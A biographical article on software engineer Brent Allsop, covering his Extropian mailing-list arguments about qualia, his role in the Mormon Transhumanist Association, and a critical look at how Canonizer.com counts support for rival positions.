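# Brent Allsop: software engineer, Extropian and founder of Canonizer.com

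## Who is Brent Allsop, and what has he worked on?

Brent Allsop (born 1959) is an American software engineer who has publicly argued about consciousness since at least 1997. He founded Canonizer.com, a website where users write competing positions on disputed questions and sign the ones they support. He also co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, a society for people who see common ground between Mormon belief and the use of technology to enhance human life.

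Allsop holds no academic post. He has a theory of consciousness, and he built Canonizer, a tool for measuring how many people agree with his theory and with other people's. Canonizer can take any topic. In *Ushering in the Millennium*, a talk to the association, Allsop (2012) said that consciousness interested him most and was therefore the most developed topic on the site. He described years of going to conferences and asking specialists which theory they held.

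Nearly all the biographical information about Allsop comes from him or from the association he helped found. The association's conference transcripts are rough (two misspell his surname), so the dates and job titles in them may be wrong.

### Qualia and the Extropians

Allsop keeps coming back to qualia (singular "quale"), the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of salt. A chemist can say exactly what sodium chloride is, and a physiologist can trace the signal it sets off from the tongue to the brain. Someone who had never tasted salt could learn all of this and, it seems, still not know what salt tastes like. The missing thing is a quale. Philosophers disagree about whether anything would really be missing, and some think a complete account of what the brain does would leave nothing out.

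Allsop himself defines qualia more ambitiously than that. In *Representational Qualia Theory*, Allsop (2010) took qualia to be the stuff from which the brain builds everything a person consciously knows. On this view, someone looking at a tree has knowledge of the tree that is made of green, while the tree itself only reflects light of a certain wavelength. A person can accept that salt has a taste without accepting any of this. In later talks, he uses "redness" for the quality of the experience, to distinguish it from "red", the property of the strawberry or the light.

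He first worked these ideas out among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and restricted intelligence. The Extropians were an early branch of that movement. They took their name from "extropy", a word they coined as the opposite of entropy. Their glossary, reprinted in Nanotechnology Now's *Extropian Sites*, defines it as a measure of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The Observer (1995), a British newspaper, put the Extropians on the cover of its magazine, and its reporter described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. The prime mover was Max More, a thirty-year-old from Bristol who had founded the Extropy Institute.

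The institute's magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*. Much of the debate took place by email, however. Every message to the discussion list went to all subscribers, and anyone could reply, so a software engineer with no standing in philosophy could debate the nature of experience there. Public archives still hold these discussions.

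The hosts who introduced Allsop at the association's conferences in 2012 and 2013 said he had been active among Extropians since 1994. Allsop (2013), in *Mormon Transhumanist Association Member Survey 2012 Summary*, recalled that getting onto the list took him over a year. The transcript of that talk gives 1990 as the year he discovered the group, but 1994 is the safer date because both hosts gave it, one of them apparently reading from a note Allsop had supplied. He then volunteered as the group's web administrator, which he remembered as lonely work in a basement. In June 2001 he went to Extro-5, an Extropian conference. Allsop (2001), in *Question for Ray Kurzweil*, told the list that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had signed his copy of a book there but had no time for his questions about qualia.

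### Education and employment

Allsop has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Utah, with a minor in psychology, according to the conference introductions, which don't include a year. In the 2013 talk, he joked about having a "mere bachelor's degree" in a room full of people with doctorates.

Allsop sent his 1997 post *The copy paradox* and another in January 1998 from Hewlett-Packard's email domain for Fort Collins, Colorado, where the computer maker had an engineering site. These posts are the earliest evidence of a job, since such an address usually means employment, though contractors sometimes get one too. Fort Collins is in northern Colorado, which fits his recollection of joining a group called Atheists of Northern Colorado. His published biographies don't mention Hewlett-Packard, and his role there and the dates he started and left are unknown.

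Allsop's next employer on record is 3M Health Information Systems, which made software for medical coding. Medical coding turns a patient's record into the standard codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. In Solventum's *Cheers to 40 years* (2023), David Bacon, who had been with the business for 37 years, recounts that John D. Morgan and a partner started a firm called Code 3 in 1978 and sold it to 3M in 1983. Morgan believed that the computer should learn the metaphors of medicine, and that idea became the basis of the company's coding program, Codefinder. There is no record of which products Allsop worked on.

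The only firm date for Allsop's job at 3M is April 2012, when the conference host said he was "currently" a senior software engineer at the 3M division. A year later the host said only "software engineer" and named no company. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Brent Allsop*, an undated profile, says he works at 3M, which cannot be right as written because 3M spun off its health care business, including the coding software, as a separate company, Solventum, in 2024. Solventum's *Brinton Frisby*, a manager's staff biography, describes a career that continued from the old division into the new company. Allsop may also have moved to Solventum, or he may have retired or left 3M years earlier. The association's *Humanity Transfigured* page lists him as "Tech Entrepreneur, Founder of Canonizer.com".

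Canonizer dates from 2006, according to the association's profile, and Allsop gave his affiliation on the 2010 paper as Canonizer LLC. So he ran the site alongside a job in medical software for at least part of the time it has existed.

### The Mormon Transhumanist Association

Allsop grew up in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (LDS), the largest of the Mormon churches, and served as a missionary in Sendai, Japan. When he came home, he started looking into other belief systems and found atheism and humanism the most attractive.

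Some of his early posts criticize the church. In August 1997, in the thread *Extropy in the personal sphere*, he wanted Extropians to warn people more bluntly so that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would spread faster. In the same message, he complained that belief systems like the LDS one were "so successful at preying on" people who want to be told what to do. He sounded friendlier five months later, in the thread *Mormon Extropianism* (1998). Another subscriber had written about being raised LDS, doubting many of the religion's claims for lack of evidence, and being most affected by its "extropian aspects". Allsop replied, "This sounds exactly like me!" and added that he wished there were more LDS Extropians. In a June 1999 post, he called himself more or less an atheist investigating the church and asked whether any other Mormons or ex-Mormons were reading.

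The association that eventually gave him such company grew out of conversations that began around 2004. In *Mormonism and Transhumanism*, Lincoln Cannon, Allsop and colleagues (2006) described a group of friends who noticed that their faith was active about many things but passive about immortality, resurrection and the creation of new worlds. They saw science and technology as the obvious way to act on those hopes, and toyed with the name "Foundation for Immortality and Resurrection Science and Technology". Cannon (2007), the association's first president, wrote in *Independent Mormon Transhumanists* that the founders had not heard the word "transhumanism" at that point. He told The Good Men Project in *If you're a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist* that they came across it later, while working out what kind of organisation to set up.

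That cannot be true of Allsop, who had been posting to the Extropian list for at least seven years by then. Either he joined the conversation after it had started, or Cannon was speaking for the others. In Allsop's own short account, he often felt he didn't fit in, eventually found people who shared both his optimism and a religious bond, and founded the association with them. Cannon does not credit him with telling the others about transhumanism, though that would be a natural guess.

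The association was founded on 3 March 2006, according to its timeline. Cannon recalled in *A Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* (2017) that it had fourteen founders, one of whom used the pseudonym Martin Wood. They adopted a constitution that May. In July the group became the first religious affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association, which was then the main secular body and is now called Humanity+.

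Allsop's clearest contribution to the first year is the 2006 paper, which he wrote with Cannon and four others. Cannon gave a presentation based on it that August at the Sunstone symposium, an annual conference on Mormonism in Salt Lake City, and a version of it became the cover article of *Sunstone* magazine in 2007. In that version, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's summary (2007), the members paired Mormon expectations with transhumanist ones. They compared the Millennium to the Technological Singularity, a predicted burst of runaway technological change, and Joseph Smith's teaching of worlds without end to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. It is not known who wrote which part, and Cannon's history doesn't list Allsop as an officer.

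His unbelief has not marginalised him within the group. Cannon (2014), in *What is a Mormon Transhumanist?*, remarked that few organisations would bring atheist progressives and theist conservatives together. Allsop was one of two other members who spoke in that conference session. Three years later, Cannon cheerfully pointed him out to the audience as a "Mormon atheist".

Allsop presented the association's 2012 member survey at its conference in April 2013. He gave few figures aloud. Most members lived in the Americas, most were about the age of Generation X, and they were highly educated. Some belonged to other religions. As an atheist, he had been watching one chart in particular. In its first three years, atheists seemed to be gaining while theists declined, but theists also rose sharply in the last two. He sensibly drew no conclusion from this, because the whole group was growing and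 only some members had answered.

He was excited by the association's growth. He said membership had grown by at least about 25 percent every year and had reached about 250. The association's timeline supports this, listing 133 members at the end of 2011 and 241 a year later. He attributed the jump to ordinary members joining in work that the board had done alone. The host thought the first annual conference, free advertising from Google and appearances on Mormon podcasts had all helped.

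Allsop then projected, not altogether seriously, that the association would catch up with the LDS church in about fifty years, since the church had never grown by more than about 6 percent a year. That estimate holds only if the church does not grow at all. If the association started with 250 members and grew by 25 percent a year, while the church started with 12 million and grew by 6 percent, they would draw level after about 65 years. The association's growth slowed soon afterwards, to 18 percent in 2015 and 12 percent in 2016. It now lists 1,268 members, whereas steady growth of 25 percent would have taken it past four thousand by the end of 2025.

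The talk is better evidence of why he stayed. He contrasted the association with the atheist groups he had tried, which were four or five people in somebody's living room. One asked for dues by PayPal, but his payment came back because nobody was there to collect it. He also recalled that Humanity+ cut its tie with the Mormons in 2010, and that they organised, voted for sympathetic candidates at the next board election and won the affiliation back within months. He admired this ability to organise and credited the LDS church with it too, which was a big change from his 1997 post.

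### "All spirit is matter"

Joseph Smith, the founder of the Mormon movement, taught that all spirit is a finer kind of matter that only purer eyes can discern. In *Detecting Qualia*, Allsop (2015) said that as a boy he took this to mean magical stuff in another world, out of reach of science. He now reads it as a statement about brains.

In his 2024 talk *All Spirit is Matter*, Allsop argued that the redness of a strawberry belongs to the viewer's knowledge of it, not to the strawberry itself, and that this knowledge is something in the brain, made of matter. He imagined a device that swaps red and green somewhere between the strawberry and the brain, whether in a phone camera or behind the retina. The strawberry would then look green, though it hadn't changed. He argued that a surgeon who opened the skull would see no redness, because observing from outside yields only a description, while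 the person whose brain it is has the quality directly. Allsop takes "purer eyes" to mean this direct access, and he calls redness and greenness "spiritual qualities".

He also accounts for the spirit. He says the brain builds a model of the world that includes the body, with a model of the self looking out from behind the body's eyes. Unlike a modelled street, which corresponds to a real street, the modelled self corresponds to nothing outside the brain. In his view it is still a real thing inside the brain, and during an out-of-body experience it seems to float free.

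In 2015 he said his reading of Smith had changed once he began surveying opinion on consciousness, which would put the change in 2006 or later. He used the vocabulary earlier, in a paper published in 2010 but completed in April 2001, according to a note in it. There he described a "spirit world" made of qualia, "entirely non-supernatural" and open to scientific test.

The strawberry argument has a gap. The swap shows that how a thing looks depends on what reaches the brain, but not that some matter in the brain has redness as a property. Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of, can accept the whole demonstration.

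The match with Smith is looser still. In 2012 Allsop said that well over half of the experts backed representational qualia theory, the position he supports on Canonizer, and he challenged anyone to put it into the language of Smith's day better than Smith had. That figure comes from his own survey. Almost any theory on which the mind is physical would fit "all spirit is matter" equally well. The association states in its profile that he regards the convergence as evidence that prophecy and science can reach the same truths. In the talks he claimed less, calling the likeness surprising and the line about purer eyes a brilliant insight. That line is the only part of the saying that favours his theory over its rivals, and only for someone who already accepts that experience detects a property of matter that instruments miss.

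## How did he come to write about consciousness?

Allsop worked out his theory in replies to other subscribers on the Extropian list. One of the clearest early versions appears in a November 1997 thread, where a subscriber had asked who he would be if he digitised his brain and ran it on two computers. Anders Sandberg, another regular, suggested that consciousness is "instantiated information", in which case a computer with the right software could experience red.

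Allsop objected that this left something out. A transistor can stand for "stop" in one state and "go" in the other, and nothing changes if an engineer swaps the two states along with the rule for reading them. If someone swapped red and green in a person's experience, the meanings could stay the same, but the experience would be very different. He asked whether Sandberg would be happy to know the taste of salt only as a bit that was on or off, plus a table of everything people had ever said about it.

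### "Only salty is like salty"

Ramez Naam, who posted from a Microsoft address, took Sandberg's side. Naam (1997) pointed out that tasting salt involves far more than a single bit of information. Thousands of sensors set off tens of thousands of neurons, which fire at different speeds and in different patterns across a region of the brain. Naam thought that having a sensation was simply holding that much information, so any being that represented salt richly enough would have to experience it. He also doubted the colour swap, because colours affect stress and attention in fairly predictable ways, and a person who suddenly saw green fires would therefore react to fire differently.

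The next day, 12 November, Allsop agreed with much of this. He accepted that sensations are consequences of brain states, that science could one day distinguish the sensations people share from those that vary, and that swapped colours might change how someone reacts. But he did not accept that a rich enough representation is the experience. He replied that "Only salty is like salty", however detailed the model.

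This is a weak argument, because nobody disputes that salty is like itself. Naam asked whether the whole pattern of firing *is* salty, and whether a computer could have it too, and the slogan is compatible with either answer. The two men also disagreed less than it seemed, since Naam expected someone with a very different neural structure to taste salt differently. Allsop thought the physical material mattered as well as the structure, but he offered no evidence for that.

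He did have an idea for how to get some. In his "effing" process, a sensing machine would monitor all the neural activity that goes with one person's taste of salt. It would send that information to a second person, whose brain had an added piece of cortex able to produce any sensation. The second person would then have the same sensation, and might well say that salt doesn't taste like that to them. Allsop imagined using the same process to find out what it is like to be a bat.

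He wanted to give computers the extra hardware too, and guessed that it would make them many times more intelligent. Until then, he thought, an honest computer should admit that it had no sensations, and a programmer who gave it stock phrases about the taste of salt would be making it lie. He expected a truly intelligent AI to work out that it had no experience of salt and to say so, unless it was trying to pass as human. A day later Allsop bet that no neural network of the time produced sensations. He compared such networks to the neurons of the retina, which process information before a person is conscious of it.

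It's hard to see how the honest machine would discover that it had nothing to report. A program that closely copied a human brain would go through the same steps as the human and conclude that it knew what salt tastes like. If Allsop is right, that conclusion is false, but being honest and intelligent wouldn't help the program correct it.

### Earlier posts, and the word "eff"

Allsop had been making this case since at least June 1997, when the list was discussing uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Sandberg had proposed add-on brain lobes, identical in everyone, for exchanging skills and memories. On 12 June Allsop responded by imagining an extra visual cortex that would reproduce what somebody else was seeing. He also included the remark about salt tasting different.

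The name came soon afterwards, if he didn't have it already. On 15 June, Allsop (1997) wrote in *Consciousness and the Cartesian Theater* that people would be able to "eff feelings", and the words "As I said before" imply that he had used the verb earlier. By 4 November he had the full phrase. He was explaining that the idea of a perfect copy of oneself is so unsettling because the original can't tell whether the copy feels anything. "We simply must be able to 'eff' the ineffable", he wrote, and then the original could check.

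Allsop does not explain in his posts or later talks what first drew him to the subject. His interest certainly predates these messages, because in July 1997 he recalled "great conversations" on another forum with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Allsop came closest to a personal account on 13 June, when a subscriber asked why he preferred the term "spiritual stuff". He replied that people have no idea what "qualia" means, and that scientists' avoidance of the "S word" had caused the divide between scientific and religious thinking. He cited *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, by Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, for the view that science was about to find out what consciousness is made of. He also warned that a purely abstract copy of a person would be a "zombie" that acts like the original but feels nothing. Allsop hoped to escape death, and if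 his theory is right, uploading to the wrong material would kill him and leave a convincing imitation. This may have motivated his writing, though he doesn't present it as a motive.

### What would count as evidence?

John K Clark argued with Allsop for weeks that summer. In *Consciousness*, Clark (1997) complained that theories of consciousness are far too easy to invent, because they could only explain behaviour and Allsop's theory didn't even do that. He argued that since hydrogen atoms are all alike and the body keeps replacing its matter, what makes a person must be the arrangement of that matter, which is information. He concluded that if two brains do the same thing, there is only one mind.

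Allsop replied that someone wearing glasses that invert colours would act as before but have a very different experience. Clark then supposed that the colours had been inverted from birth, so that the person had no memory of the old ones, and asked what evidence there was that anything would be different. Allsop thought it absurd to suppose that nothing would be different, and said the burden of proof was on Clark.

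Clark also wanted to know how anyone could test a theory of experience. Suppose a researcher in the year 2525 announces one, and a subject says that the predicted taste is nothing like salt. Who is right? Allsop (1997) answered that researchers would test the theory like any other law of physics. They would find the brain activity that goes with a salty taste and check whether two people both have it. If one didn't, they would rewire that person's brain and predict that salt would now taste different. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory has no facts to explain, since the prediction could fail.

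The effing machine doesn't fully answer the question about other minds. Hal Finney, another subscriber, suggested to Allsop that a person receiving someone else's experience might be filtering it through their own consciousness. Allsop accepted this for love but doubted it for the color red or the taste of salt. In November Holger Wagner told Allsop that the machine would give you an interesting new experience, but that it would still be your own and would prove nothing about anybody else's. Wagner seems right, because the machine copies brain activity, and someone has to assume that the same activity feels the same in both brains.

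In July, Allsop (1997) had made a stronger proposal in *Uploading*, to join the brains. A person can tell that the red from one eye matches the red from the other, because both belong to one conscious world. Two joined people could compare their reds in the same way. This gets around Wagner's objection if the surgery leaves each person's red unchanged.

Clark's other long-running question was why evolution would produce qualia if intelligence was possible without them. In November 1999 Allsop answered that qualia are excellent for representing information because they differ so much from one another. Nobody confuses the smell of a flower with warmth, but people quickly lose track of ones and zeros. So evolution could have had a reason to use qualia even if some other material would also have worked. But an animal built from that other material might behave in the same way. Clark (1998) had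 already concluded that, without a link to behaviour, there is no reason to prefer one theory of consciousness to another.

### Do qualia only seem to exist?

By late 1999 Allsop was relying heavily on the example of a paint store's colour-matching machine. The machine can distinguish and remember more colours than any human, but he thought it obvious that nothing inside it is like red. Glen Finney, another subscriber, wrote that an AI might be intelligent, self-aware and deserving of rights without having qualia, and that qualia might or might not emerge by themselves. Allsop agreed that abstract machines would one day be as capable as people, but he called the idea of emergence absurd and said that a machine asked what red is like could at best lie.

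The paint machine shows that a system can handle a lot of colour data without any obvious experience of colour. Naam could accept that, because he was talking about tens of thousands of neurons in a brain. Allsop thought such appeals to complexity were a trick for claiming that the missing parts of a theory were somewhere in the complexity.

The sharpest objections came in February 2000, in a thread about Kurzweil's predictions. One subscriber asked why rational people believed in qualia as something semi-supernatural. Allsop said he didn't. He thought qualia were natural properties of brain tissue, and that scientists studying neurons should ask both how the tissue behaves and what it is like for the tissue to behave that way. Another subscriber, Madame Ubiquitous, asked whether the burden of proof wasn't on whoever makes the positive claim.

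Allsop gave his best reply to that three months earlier, in a message to Glen Finney. He argued that everything beyond the senses could be an illusion, and that people know only their own qualia for certain. This might satisfy someone who already believes in qualia, but it doesn't give a doubter anything to examine.

Bryan Moss then suggested that finding a mechanism in the brain that makes qualia appear to exist would be evidence against them, though he took no side on whether they do exist. Allsop replied with the example of a pencil standing in a glass of water. When the pencil looks bent, he argued, the viewer has a model of it that is built from qualia and really is bent. He concluded that appearances are themselves made of qualia, so it makes no sense to say that qualia merely appear to exist. When Moss rephrased the idea as a mechanism that "fools you into thinking you Experience the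 world", Allsop answered that this didn't even seem logically possible.

He had used the same argument since 1997 against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in *Consciousness Explained* that it only seems to us that we have qualia. In another post on the Cartesian theatre, Allsop called this an "obviously silly statement". Even Clark half agreed, dismissing Dennett's claim as wordplay and saying that if it seems to you that you have qualia, then you do.

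I don't think the argument works, and Allsop's own example shows why.

Allsop (1999) described putting a filter over the sensor of a colour-detecting machine so that it gets the colour wrong. He wrote that it would "seem" to the machine to be a different colour, though he held that the machine has no qualia. If a machine can misrepresent a colour without qualia, a brain might misrepresent itself as having qualia when it has none. Allsop could reply that human knowledge, unlike the machine's, consists of qualia, but that assumes the point in dispute.

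### From list posts to a paper

In January 2001 subscribers were discussing physicists' list of eleven great questions about the universe. In *More important 12th question?*, Allsop (2001) proposed another: which physical phenomena have qualities such as redness, and how does the brain use them? He announced a draft paper on the subject and asked for comments. He hoped to publish it "before science makes this discovery".

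In March a subscriber called Emlyn argued in a comment that if qualia are physical, a computer can simulate them. If they are intangible but have physical effects, Emlyn added, it can simulate the effects, and by Occam's razor there is no reason to assume anything more. Allsop insisted that qualia are physical and agreed that a simulation could reproduce everything they do, but denied that it would know what salty is like. He admitted that he didn't know whether a single chemical could be red by itself or would need a set of neurons around it.

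Later that month the writer Damien Broderick told Allsop that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had been pushing one of Allsop's ideas, apparently the reply to Dennett, since about 1966. In *Qualia*, Allsop (2001) cheerfully offered to give credit if someone supplied a reference. Fodor does not appear in the published paper.

In June, Lee Corbin told him that few people accepted his ideas about effing and that many agreed with Dennett, who thought you would have to change all of a person's associations before the transfer was valid. Allsop (2001) answered that a salty taste stays the same whatever a person associates with it. To find out how many people held each view, he wrote, "we should try a survey". He founded Canonizer five years later.

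The letter to Kurzweil followed on 27 June, after Extro-5. Allsop posted it to the list as a draft, and there is no record of whether he sent it or got a reply. He asked how an AI should answer if asked what salt tastes like, and whether it would be lying if it claimed to know. He praised Kurzweil's forecasts but thought they did not account for the significance of qualia. He predicted that within "the next 10 to 20 years" scientists would have to discover the natural process that has or produces qualia, and that this would be the most significant scientific discovery so far.

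The paper came out in March 2010, in the second issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Exploration & Research*, a new journal published by QuantumDream, Inc. It's unclear how, or whether, the journal reviewed submissions. The editing was light. The paper has one title on its first page and the older one, "Qualia Theory of Consciousness", at the top of every page, and many spelling mistakes remain. Allsop was still calling it a draft in June 2001, two months after its stated completion date, and he later added an update about Canonizer.

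### The paper's argument

Allsop begins by describing perception as a chain of causes. A tree reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, the optic nerve carries a signal, and the brain produces knowledge of the tree. Each stage represents the one before it but doesn't have to resemble it. He then uses an early version of his red-green swap, with a tree instead of a strawberry, to conclude that colour is at the end of the chain, in the viewer's knowledge.

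In his talks, Allsop uses the brain's model of the world to account for the spirit. The paper also uses this model to explain phantom limb pain. On this account, the pain was always in the modelled toe, which remains after a surgeon removes the real one. Dennett had mocked theories that need a little observer watching a show inside the head. Allsop replies that his theory has no such observer, because the modelled self perceives nothing.

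Allsop then argues that scientific instruments, like the senses, detect only a thing's effects and produce symbols that somebody has to connect to the thing itself, as a chemist connects "Au" to gold. He applies this to the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who learns everything about colour in a black-and-white room and then sees a red rose. In his view, Mary had learned all the causes and effects before seeing the rose, but not what the physical stuff in a brain is like. He can therefore say that she learns something new and still hold that qualia are physical.

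He proposes connecting the symbols to the qualities with a "quale reader", a device that detects the brain process behind a particular quale. Users would calibrate it on themselves. If it reported red when the user wasn't experiencing red, or missed red when the user was, its makers would know they hadn't found the right process. Using it on other people requires the further assumption that a red quale is the same in every mind. Allsop states this assumption openly, but the device can't test it, and it is the point Wagner had pressed in 1997.

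Allsop says what would prove his theory wrong. He borrows a thought experiment from Moravec, in which a robot surgeon replaces part of a patient's brain with a computer simulation and gives the patient a switch to go back and forth between the two. If salt tastes the same either way, whatever hardware the simulation runs on, the theory is false.

But a perfect simulation would send the same signals to the patient's mouth as the original tissue did, so the patient would say that nothing had changed even if the taste had vanished. Allsop had already rejected this kind of testimony in 1997, when Hal Finney described people who moved between brain and computer and remembered being conscious in both. Allsop answered that their memories of the computer would be false, like the implanted ones in the film *Total Recall*. If he discounts such reports, it's hard to see how the switch could prove him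 wrong.

The rest of the paper is about what effing would make possible. People could see new colours for wavelengths that are now invisible, or feel what a dog feels when someone scratches its ribs. Someone embracing a friend could feel both sides of the embrace. Eventually minds might merge, and a person could move into a new body without the break in experience that makes copying frightening.

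In the paper, Allsop repeats his forecast with a question mark, suggesting that the evidence would bring most people into one camp within "10 or 20 years". He wrote those words in 2001, and the letter to Kurzweil puts the end of the period in June 2021, not in 2030, as counting from the paper's publication would suggest. Nobody has made a discovery of this kind that the field accepts. In his 2024 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Allsop said that science still can't tell us which of its descriptions of the brain describes redness.

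## What is Canonizer.com, and how does it work?

Allsop launched Canonizer in 2006. The Mormon Transhumanist Association calls it a "collaborative wiki-survey platform". To canonize a text is to accept it as official, and Allsop calls the claims people agree on "doctrines".

### Edit wars and private vocabularies

Allsop (2018) gave a full account of the problem in *Canonizer 2.0*, part of a December 2018 exchange on the Extropian list. He thought Wikipedia's crowd of volunteers checked articles very well until people disagreed and started an edit war over the one article they shared. He wanted them to move the disputed part to Canonizer, where each side could have its own page and readers could see how many people backed it. Once the dispute was over, the agreed text could go back to Wikipedia.

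Allsop also complained that experts on consciousness each write a book or article that sorts the rival theories in their own way and criticises them, often after getting them wrong. Each expert then presents a new theory in terms that nobody else uses, he wrote, and readers come away thinking that the experts agree on nothing. He believed that they agreed on a good deal but that their vocabulary hid it.

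That may be true, but it is a prediction about what people will say once they have settled what their terms mean, and the site's design makes that prediction easier to confirm than to refute.

Allsop worked on Canonizer alone for some years. During that time, someone who wanted to build a similar site posted *Proposal for a structured agreement tool* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. A commenter replied that Canonizer already had most of the proposed features. Anyone who wanted to see its source code had to download two zip files. The most active topic at the time was "What is God?"

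### From a first camp to a shared one

A user opens a topic, such as theories of consciousness, and writes a statement of one position. The statement and the people who sign it make up a camp. Someone who disagrees starts a second camp by writing a rival statement. The two sides then look for claims they both accept, negotiate the wording and put the result in a broader camp above their own. Allsop's example of a shared claim is that the question is "approachable via science". The original camps become sub-camps and keep the points they disagree on. As more people join, the topic grows into a tree, with widely accepted claims at the top and disputes further down.

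According to an unsigned summary on LessWrong's page about debate tools, a proposed change to a camp's statement goes live after a week unless a supporter objects. This lets supporters stop others from rewriting a statement they have signed. If a supporter objects, the people who want the change can start a new camp or put their addition in a sub-camp.

Supporters who don't object within a week count as agreeing, even if they are on holiday or signed years ago and never came back. The summary describes a week without objections as "guaranteeing unanimous agreement" among the signers, but a camp of busy academics could end up with a statement that half of them have never read.

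Allsop expects a camp's members to try hard to stay together, because a camp that splits loses numbers and influence. He also wants each camp to state what would prove it wrong, so that experimenters know what to test. As results come in, supporters of failed theories should switch camps, until only one camp is left. In 2018 he said that data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had already falsified one camp, though he didn't say which.

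When Allsop presented the site to the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2012, the idea of a single surviving camp worried an audience member, who brought up the Tower of Babel and asked whether people would have to conform, since contention can be useful. Allsop agreed that diversity was "the most important thing" and said that anything anyone could want has value. He wanted consensus on what is true and what works.

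Counting supporters is a poor way to find out what is true. According to LessWrong's summary, a theory counts as falsified when experts abandon its camp, but they might do that because of an experiment or because the theory has gone out of fashion. Allsop proposed measuring the quality of a new argument by how many people it converts, but misleading arguments convert people too. Because the site keeps old versions of everything, it could provide a useful dated history of who changed their mind, which books and journal articles rarely record.

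### How the counting works

A user can support several camps in one topic. According to the commenter on LessWrong, users list the camps in order of preference and the software turns the order into numbers. They can also support another user instead of a camp, leaving the choice to someone they trust. Some users are "Mind Experts", whose opinions count for more in their own fields. The commenter didn't give the weights.

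Readers then use a menu of formulas at the side of the page to choose whose support to count, so they can compare the opinion of the mind experts with that of everyone who has signed. In his 2012 talk, Allsop imagined each person picking a couple of hundred of the world's top experts and seeing what percentage favoured each course of action. He wanted this for nutrition and for drugs that enhance thinking, where he thought outsiders had no way to tell the experts from the quacks.

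A small example shows how much depends on the reader's choice. The people, numbers and weights in it are all invented.

Ten residents of a town disagree about an old bridge. The camp that considers the bridge unsafe has two sub-camps, one for repairing it and one for replacing it. A rival camp wants to leave it alone. Ann, an engineer, signs "repair" with two of her neighbours. Bob knows nothing about bridges, so he delegates his support to Ann, which gives "repair" four supporters. Three others sign "replace". Carol ranks "replace" first and "leave it alone" second, so the software gives 0.75 of her support to "replace" and 0.25 to "leave it alone". The remaining two residents, both engineers, sign "leave it alone".

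| Camp | Everyone | Engineers only |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is unsafe (both sub-camps) | 7.75 | 1 |
| Sub-camp: repair it | 4 | 1 |
| Sub-camp: replace it | 3.75 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 2.25 | 2 |

About 78 percent of the support is for the view that the bridge is unsafe if everyone counts, but this falls to 33 percent if only the engineers count. Ann also has more influence than her neighbours. If she switches her support to "replace", Bob's support moves with hers, and "repair" drops from 4 to 2.

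Allsop is right that people won't all accept the same experts, and letting readers choose is more honest than imposing a list. But if a reader chooses experts because they share his views, the resulting percentages will favor those views.

The shared camp can also hide a disagreement. The people who want repairs and the people who want a new bridge might all sign "the bridge is unsafe", even if the first group thinks it can't carry lorries and the second thinks it is about to collapse.

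### The consciousness survey

Something similar seems to have happened in the topic Allsop cares about most. The largest camp there is representational qualia theory, which holds that conscious knowledge is made of qualities such as redness. Several narrower camps beneath it have quite different ideas about what those qualities are.

In July 2012 the narrower camps were competing for the lead. Allsop (2012) reported in an open letter to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, that most expert support was going to property dualism. Property dualists think that the qualities of experience are real properties that a purely physical description leaves out. A newer camp, Representational Functionalism, was behind. In a follow-up on the forum of PhilPapers, a website for philosophers, Allsop wrote that the functionalist camp was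 now growing fastest and was gaining on two dualist camps.

He added that every supporter of the functionalist camp accepted the important doctrines of representational qualia theory. He said the functionalists just defined "quale" in a "light" way, while the dualists used the "classic" or "ineffable" sense.

That is a large concession, because a person using a light definition might say that red things look different from green ones and mean only that the brain tells them apart and reacts to them differently. A dualist would mean that there is also something no description of those reactions would capture. Allsop had been arguing since 1997 about whether there is anything more than the reactions. Two people can sign the shared statement and still disagree completely about that, so the size of the shared camp is a poor measure of how many people accept qualia in Allsop's sense.

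By April 2013 Allsop was citing the survey in arguments on the Extropian list. *Digital Consciousness* (Rahman, 2013) quotes him as saying that about 50 experts had recorded their views. Six were in a camp for substance dualism, the view that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing. Another 34 rejected that view but, by his account, agreed with the six that qualia such as redness are the most important part of consciousness.

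The most recent figures are from early 2023, when the journal article *Physicists Don't Understand Color* (Allsop, 2023) reported 69 participants, with "more than 43 (63%)" supporting representational qualia theory. It probably says "more than" because participants can divide their support between camps, which produces fractions. Forty-three out of 69 is 62.3 percent, while 63 percent of 69 is about 43.5.

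Allsop acknowledged that the sample was still small. But if the 69 people were a random sample of consciousness researchers, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and the true figure would probably be between 52 and 74 percent, which is still a majority.

The main problem is that the participants chose to take part. Allsop found many of the experts by going to conferences and asking them about their theories. In 2012 he said that many of the site's users were Mormon transhumanists. People who think the concept of qualia is confused have little reason to join a survey run by someone who has campaigned for it for decades.

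This can badly distort the result. Suppose only 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers accept the theory. If 43 of those 100 sign up, and 26 of the other 900 do, the survey has 69 participants and 62 percent of them support the theory. The survey could show nearly the same result if 62 percent of the whole field supported it, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the total alone.

The survey shows that more than forty people supported one written statement, so the theory isn't just Allsop's. It also shows where they disagree. Allsop concluded in 2023 that most of the remaining disagreement was about the nature of qualia, a question that makes up most of the subject.

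A more conventional survey, which accompanied a review of the field by Matthias Michel and others, had a different result. Its respondents most favoured global workspace theories, according to *Consciousness – where are we?* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities. These theories hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. The two results are compatible, because someone could accept a global workspace and also think that conscious knowledge is made of qualities. But the difference is a good reason not to assume that Canonizer's leading camp represents the leading theory in the field.

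### Canonizer 2.0

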